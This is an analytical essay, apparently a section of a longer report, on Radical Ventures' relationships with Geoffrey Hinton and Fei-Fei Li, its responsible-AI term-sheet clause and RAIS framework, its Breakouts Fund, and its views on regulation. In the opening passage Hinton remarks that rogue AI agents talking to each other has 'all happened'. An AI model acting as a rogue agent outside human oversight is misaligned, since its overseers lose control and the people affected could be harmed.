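In a Guardian interview published the same day, Hinton answered Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Huang had also dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that people had recently dismissed as science fiction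 the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other, "and it's all happened".

Huang is right that the 10% to 20% figure isn't based on data, and Hinton has said that experts are guessing at the odds. Hinton's record is also mixed. In 2023 he admitted to Radical that the timing of his 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists was off by about a factor of two. But that doesn't make him wrong about everything, and the case for caution would hold even at 2% if the loss is permanent. The bus comparison does leave out what people lose by staying at home, which for AI includes the medical advances that Hinton told Radical he would hate to see slowed.

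## What the two relationships say about the firm

Radical's connections to Hinton and Li may reflect a real commitment to developing AI responsibly. They may also be ordinary business, since famous researchers help a venture firm find companies and raise money. A less flattering interpretation is that Radical is using the two researchers' reputations to appear cautious while it finances faster AI development. All three could be partly true, and Radical argues that responsible companies make better investments.

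### The responsible AI clause and framework

The best evidence of a commitment to responsible AI is what Radical demands from the companies it funds. Near the end of the Toronto event in October 2023, the head of an AI start-up asked online how to build responsibly. Jacobs answered that Radical had written an obligation to adopt responsible AI into "every single term sheet", the short document that sets an investment's main conditions before lawyers draft the full contracts. According to Coconote, he said that some of the first lawyers to read the clause tried to cross it out, and that Radical put it back.

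The story suggests that the clause was unusual and that Radical cared enough to insist on it. But Jacobs did not give the wording. Most of a term sheet is not normally binding, so the obligation matters only if it is included in the final contracts, which would also have to define "responsible AI". A company could satisfy a vague clause by publishing a page of principles. A venture firm is unlikely to sue a company it partly owns, and can probably do more through a board seat, like the one Jacobs held at Cohere.

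Jacobs also promised a framework for other investors. Radical released Responsible AI for Startups (RAIS) on 31 October 2023 at a workshop in London, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool to help investors* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes it as a spreadsheet. An investor lists the ways a start-up's product could go wrong, scores each by likelihood and seriousness, and considers how to reduce the threat. The threats fall under social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk. An investor looking at software that summarises medical records, for instance, might ask how often it would leave out an allergy, and then make sure the company had enough money for testing.

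Investors do their own scoring, and no score rules out a deal. In *Underwriting Responsible AI*, Radical's launch post, Morris and Rosenberg write that the framework should support an investment committee's thinking "rather than act as a checklist". That is reasonable for young companies whose products may not exist yet, but it also means that a firm determined to invest can complete the spreadsheet and do so whatever the scores.

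Neither the launch post nor Hemmadi's report mentions existential risk. An investor could enter it in RAIS as an unlikely threat with enormous consequences, but the method doesn't suit it well because RAIS deals with one company at a time, while Hinton is worried about where the whole industry is heading. A start-up could score well on privacy, liability and reliability and still help to speed up the AI race.

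There is some sign that safety has affected Radical's decisions. Hemmadi reports that the firm had declined to invest in certain start-ups over AI safety risks, but doesn't name them. By Jacobs's count, Radical had met 7,000 AI companies in four years and invested in about 40, so it was turning away more than 99% anyway. A refusal on safety grounds is impressive only if Radical would otherwise have invested. Jacobs gave no example of a founder who changed course because of the clause.

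Li and Hinton's part in this is unclear. Li knew the framework was coming, because she mentioned it in her own answer to the start-up's question. But Morris and Rosenberg credit the Vector Institute with helping to develop it, and mention neither researcher. Hinton advises Vector, but that connection is too indirect to credit him for the spreadsheet.

Radical also signed voluntary commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of technology founders and investors. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, summarises them as encouraging companies to set up governance, be open about how they build AI, forecast risks and benefits, test for safety and keep improving. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) reported that a group of other venture firms was drafting similar guidelines with the US Commerce Department. This kind of self-regulation is better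 than nothing, but the firms write the rules and decide whether they have followed them.

### The business value of the relationships

In July 2023, Jacobs said that investors without technical knowledge would "get burned" in the AI boom, while Radical could tell what was real. *Radical’s Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment* (Hemmadi, 2023) also quotes his claim that founders accept Radical's money "even at a discount" compared with the top funds, because the firm offers more than money. If he is right, and access to someone like Li is part of the offer, then her connection with Radical helps the firm buy shares at a lower price.

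He credited the firm's technical judgement to the founders' own experience of building AI products at Layer 6, not to Hinton or Li. Radical's investment in Cohere supports his account. The firm decided in late 2018 or early 2019 that large language models would matter to businesses, and worked with Cohere's founders for six months before the company legally existed. It then wrote Cohere's first cheque in 2019, according to U of T News' *Jordan Jacobs on AI’s ‘profound’ implications, responsible development*. Li became a Scientific Partner years later. Frosst was a protégé of Hinton's, but it isn't known whether Hinton introduced him to Radical.

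World Labs is a clearer case of a relationship leading to a deal, because Li was already working with Radical when she started the company. Discovery Loop may be another, since Jacobs had already met Dean through the NeurIPS conversation with Hinton, although a founder of Dean's standing could have chosen from many investors.

The relationships also help Radical reach founders before they have a company. Radical ended its account of the Toronto conversation by inviting AI researchers interested in entrepreneurship to join the rest of the Masterclass. Thousands had watched the conversation, and few venture firms could attract such an audience without Hinton and Li. The firm was still advertising its connection with Li in December 2025, when it introduced her, in the same newsletter issue as Jacobs's post on Hinton and Dean, as its Scientific Partner and the head of one of its portfolio companies.

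It is harder to tell how much the two researchers help Radical raise money. On 15 September 2026, Radical Ventures (2026) announced the first close of the Radical Breakouts Fund, which it called the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. At a first close, a fund accepts its first commitments and can start investing while it raises more. BetaKit's *Radical Ventures launches Canada’s largest AI fund with $1-billion USD first close* (2026) reports that the fund had well over US$1 billion at this stage. Its limited partners include the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, PSP Investments, two Ontario pension funds (HOOPP and OPTrust), TD, BMO and CI Global Asset Management.

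The record depends on money that Radical had yet to raise. According to BetaKit, the first close was about the same size as the fund of just over $1 billion that Georgian, another Toronto firm, raised in 2021. Radical expects to raise several billion in total, which would make its fund much larger than Georgian's.

The fund will back companies that Radical believes could one day be worth a trillion dollars. It will choose only about 12, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Jacobs presented the fund as a way to keep successful Canadian companies from depending on American money, but he also plans to invest in Silicon Valley, New York and London.

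Hinton and Li may have made Radical more credible to these investors, but the fund's growth doesn't show that they did. The two big pension investors and TD had already backed Radical's 2019 fund, more than three years before Li became a Scientific Partner. AI companies had also soared in value, and Canadian institutions were making large commitments around the investment summit at which Radical announced the fund. Other firms benefited too, including Intrepid Growth Partners, a newcomer that raised US$525 million for its first AI fund. Separating the researchers' contribution from these other factors would require the pension funds' own assessments of Radical.

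The Breakouts Fund also weakens the case for Radical's influence over safety. Radical designed RAIS for early-stage companies, where a venture firm may own a fifth of the shares and sit on the board. A $1 billion fund split evenly among 12 companies would put about $83 million into each, which buys less than 1% of a company worth $10 billion. Radical could still insist on its clause when it leads a round, but a company of that size could easily refuse because it has many other investors to turn to.

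### Radical on regulation and existential risk

Radical has said much more about regulation than about existential risk. In the July 2023 interview, Jacobs welcomed "good clear regulation" that was consistent between countries, and said the firm was heavily engaged in discussions with governments. He wanted rules to limit bad uses of AI and support good ones, such as curing cancer. He also said limited partners had been asking about governance much more in the previous two or three months. Radical was turning its internal practice into RAIS at about the same time, and investor demand may have been one reason for doing so.

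Early in 2024, Jacobs was more critical of Canada's draft AI legislation. In Torys' *Demonstrating value in the AI startup race* (2024), he complained that it was specific only about its penalties, which included jail and massive fines, and left the rest to the minister and future regulations. He warned that founders and investment would leave if Canada's rules didn't fit with those in the United States. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a company can't comply with rules that nobody has written. Industries threaten that companies will leave over many kinds of regulation, and Radical had an obvious interest in making that threat. The draft law failed in January 2025, according to law professor Teresa Scassa's testimony to a parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca.

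Hinton's view of that law is unknown. The Logic reported that an email about an open letter supporting the law listed him as a signatory, but that he withdrew before the final version. He could have withdrawn for many reasons, so this doesn't show that he agreed with Jacobs.

Jacobs's position is closer to Li's than to Hinton's. He and Li both focus on how people use AI, and both worry that heavy legal liability will drive away developers. Li has asked for more from government than Jacobs did in these interviews, especially public computing power for universities. Hinton's call for a ban on developing superintelligence goes well beyond anything Jacobs has proposed.

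Jacobs has mostly left the subject of existential risk to his guests. At an event in Toronto, he gave Hinton time to explain the danger, and noted with approval that governments had begun to take such warnings seriously. But when U of T News asked him in 2024 about AI's progress and the "alarming warnings" about it, he talked about the replacement of software, scientific discoveries and cancer. He told Torys that the next ten years might bring significant leaps towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and didn't mention any danger from it. He may think the risk is small, or worry about it privately. Either way, a firm that expects such leaps and finances them ought to explain how it thinks they can be made safe.

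Radical looks cautious next to some of its competitors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto in October 2023 that listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress. Morris and Rosenberg rejected that view in their launch post about two weeks later. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, Andreessen's partner, as a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047. The two firms still invested together in World Labs.

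### Borrowed caution

On a suspicious interpretation, Radical gains the trust that comes with Hinton's warnings without having to act on them. Its returns depend on AI companies growing quickly. It invites Hinton, the best-known critic of the AI race, to open a course on starting AI companies, and reports that participants left "feeling optimistic". Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute, which helped make RAIS, told Hemmadi that the framework was not designed to slow down AI or even deal-making.

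Rojas predicted that other venture firms would make up their own frameworks "just for a branding exercise". He was not talking about Radical, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether its framework is more than branding without seeing which deals it had stopped. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* makes a milder complaint in the rest of its headline, "Now they need to do the work", and points to funds such as Juniper Ventures that invest specifically in making AI secure and beneficial. Radical invests in AI of every kind, so responsibility is a condition of its investments rather than their purpose.

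The May 2023 interview is good evidence that Radical does not use Hinton only for his name. At the end, Brindle asked how researchers could make sure their advances were responsible. Hinton told them to think hard about which needed more creative people, "making deep learning work better, or ensuring that its outcomes are good". This is awkward advice for a firm that wants researchers to start companies, but Radical published it on its own blog. A firm that wanted his name without his message would have edited him more heavily.

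Radical's Toronto event also seems to have got Hinton's message across. Steve Engels, who teaches computer science at the University of Toronto, said that Hinton's appeal for more research on reducing AI's risks resonated with the students at a watch party. One student told the university that the talk had helped convince her to take a further degree, because academics can explore questions such as privacy and fairness more easily.

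Li's endorsement when she joined Radical helps the firm's reputation for caution more than Hinton's statements do, because she vouched for the firm itself. Hinton has praised some of the companies Radical backs, but his warnings are about AI and don't show that any investor is careful.

### Hinton's financial interest

Hinton invested in Radical months before his warnings about AI became front-page news, and he has also backed AI companies directly. If governments slowed AI down as he now wants, some of these investments would probably lose value. This counts in favour of his sincerity, since keeping quiet would have been the easiest way to protect his money.

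But it is not conclusive. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the largest AI developers most, and it might even help a company like Cohere, which competes with them for business customers. Warnings that AI could outthink humanity are also a sign to investors of how powerful it might become. And without knowing how much Hinton has invested, we can't say what he stands to lose. If it is a small part of his wealth, the risk of losing it would hardly influence him.

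Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from AI but still invests in it. Judging by what he told Radical and said when he joined CuspAI, he wants the useful applications and fears the race to build something smarter than people. That reasoning fits Waabi well, because a self-driving truck is unlikely to threaten human survival. It fits Cohere less well, because its language models are general-purpose. It also fits Discovery Loop less well, because AI that speeds up science and engineering could cure diseases but could also speed up AI research. The Breakouts Fund makes it harder to separate useful applications from the race, since the companies most likely to be worth a trillion dollars may well include some that are building the most capable models.

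Hinton's stake in Radical doesn't make him responsible for where the firm draws that line. If he invested as an ordinary limited partner, he hasn't endorsed its portfolio any more than a teacher whose pension fund backs Radical has. His direct investments are better evidence of what he thinks is worth building, because he chose those companies himself.
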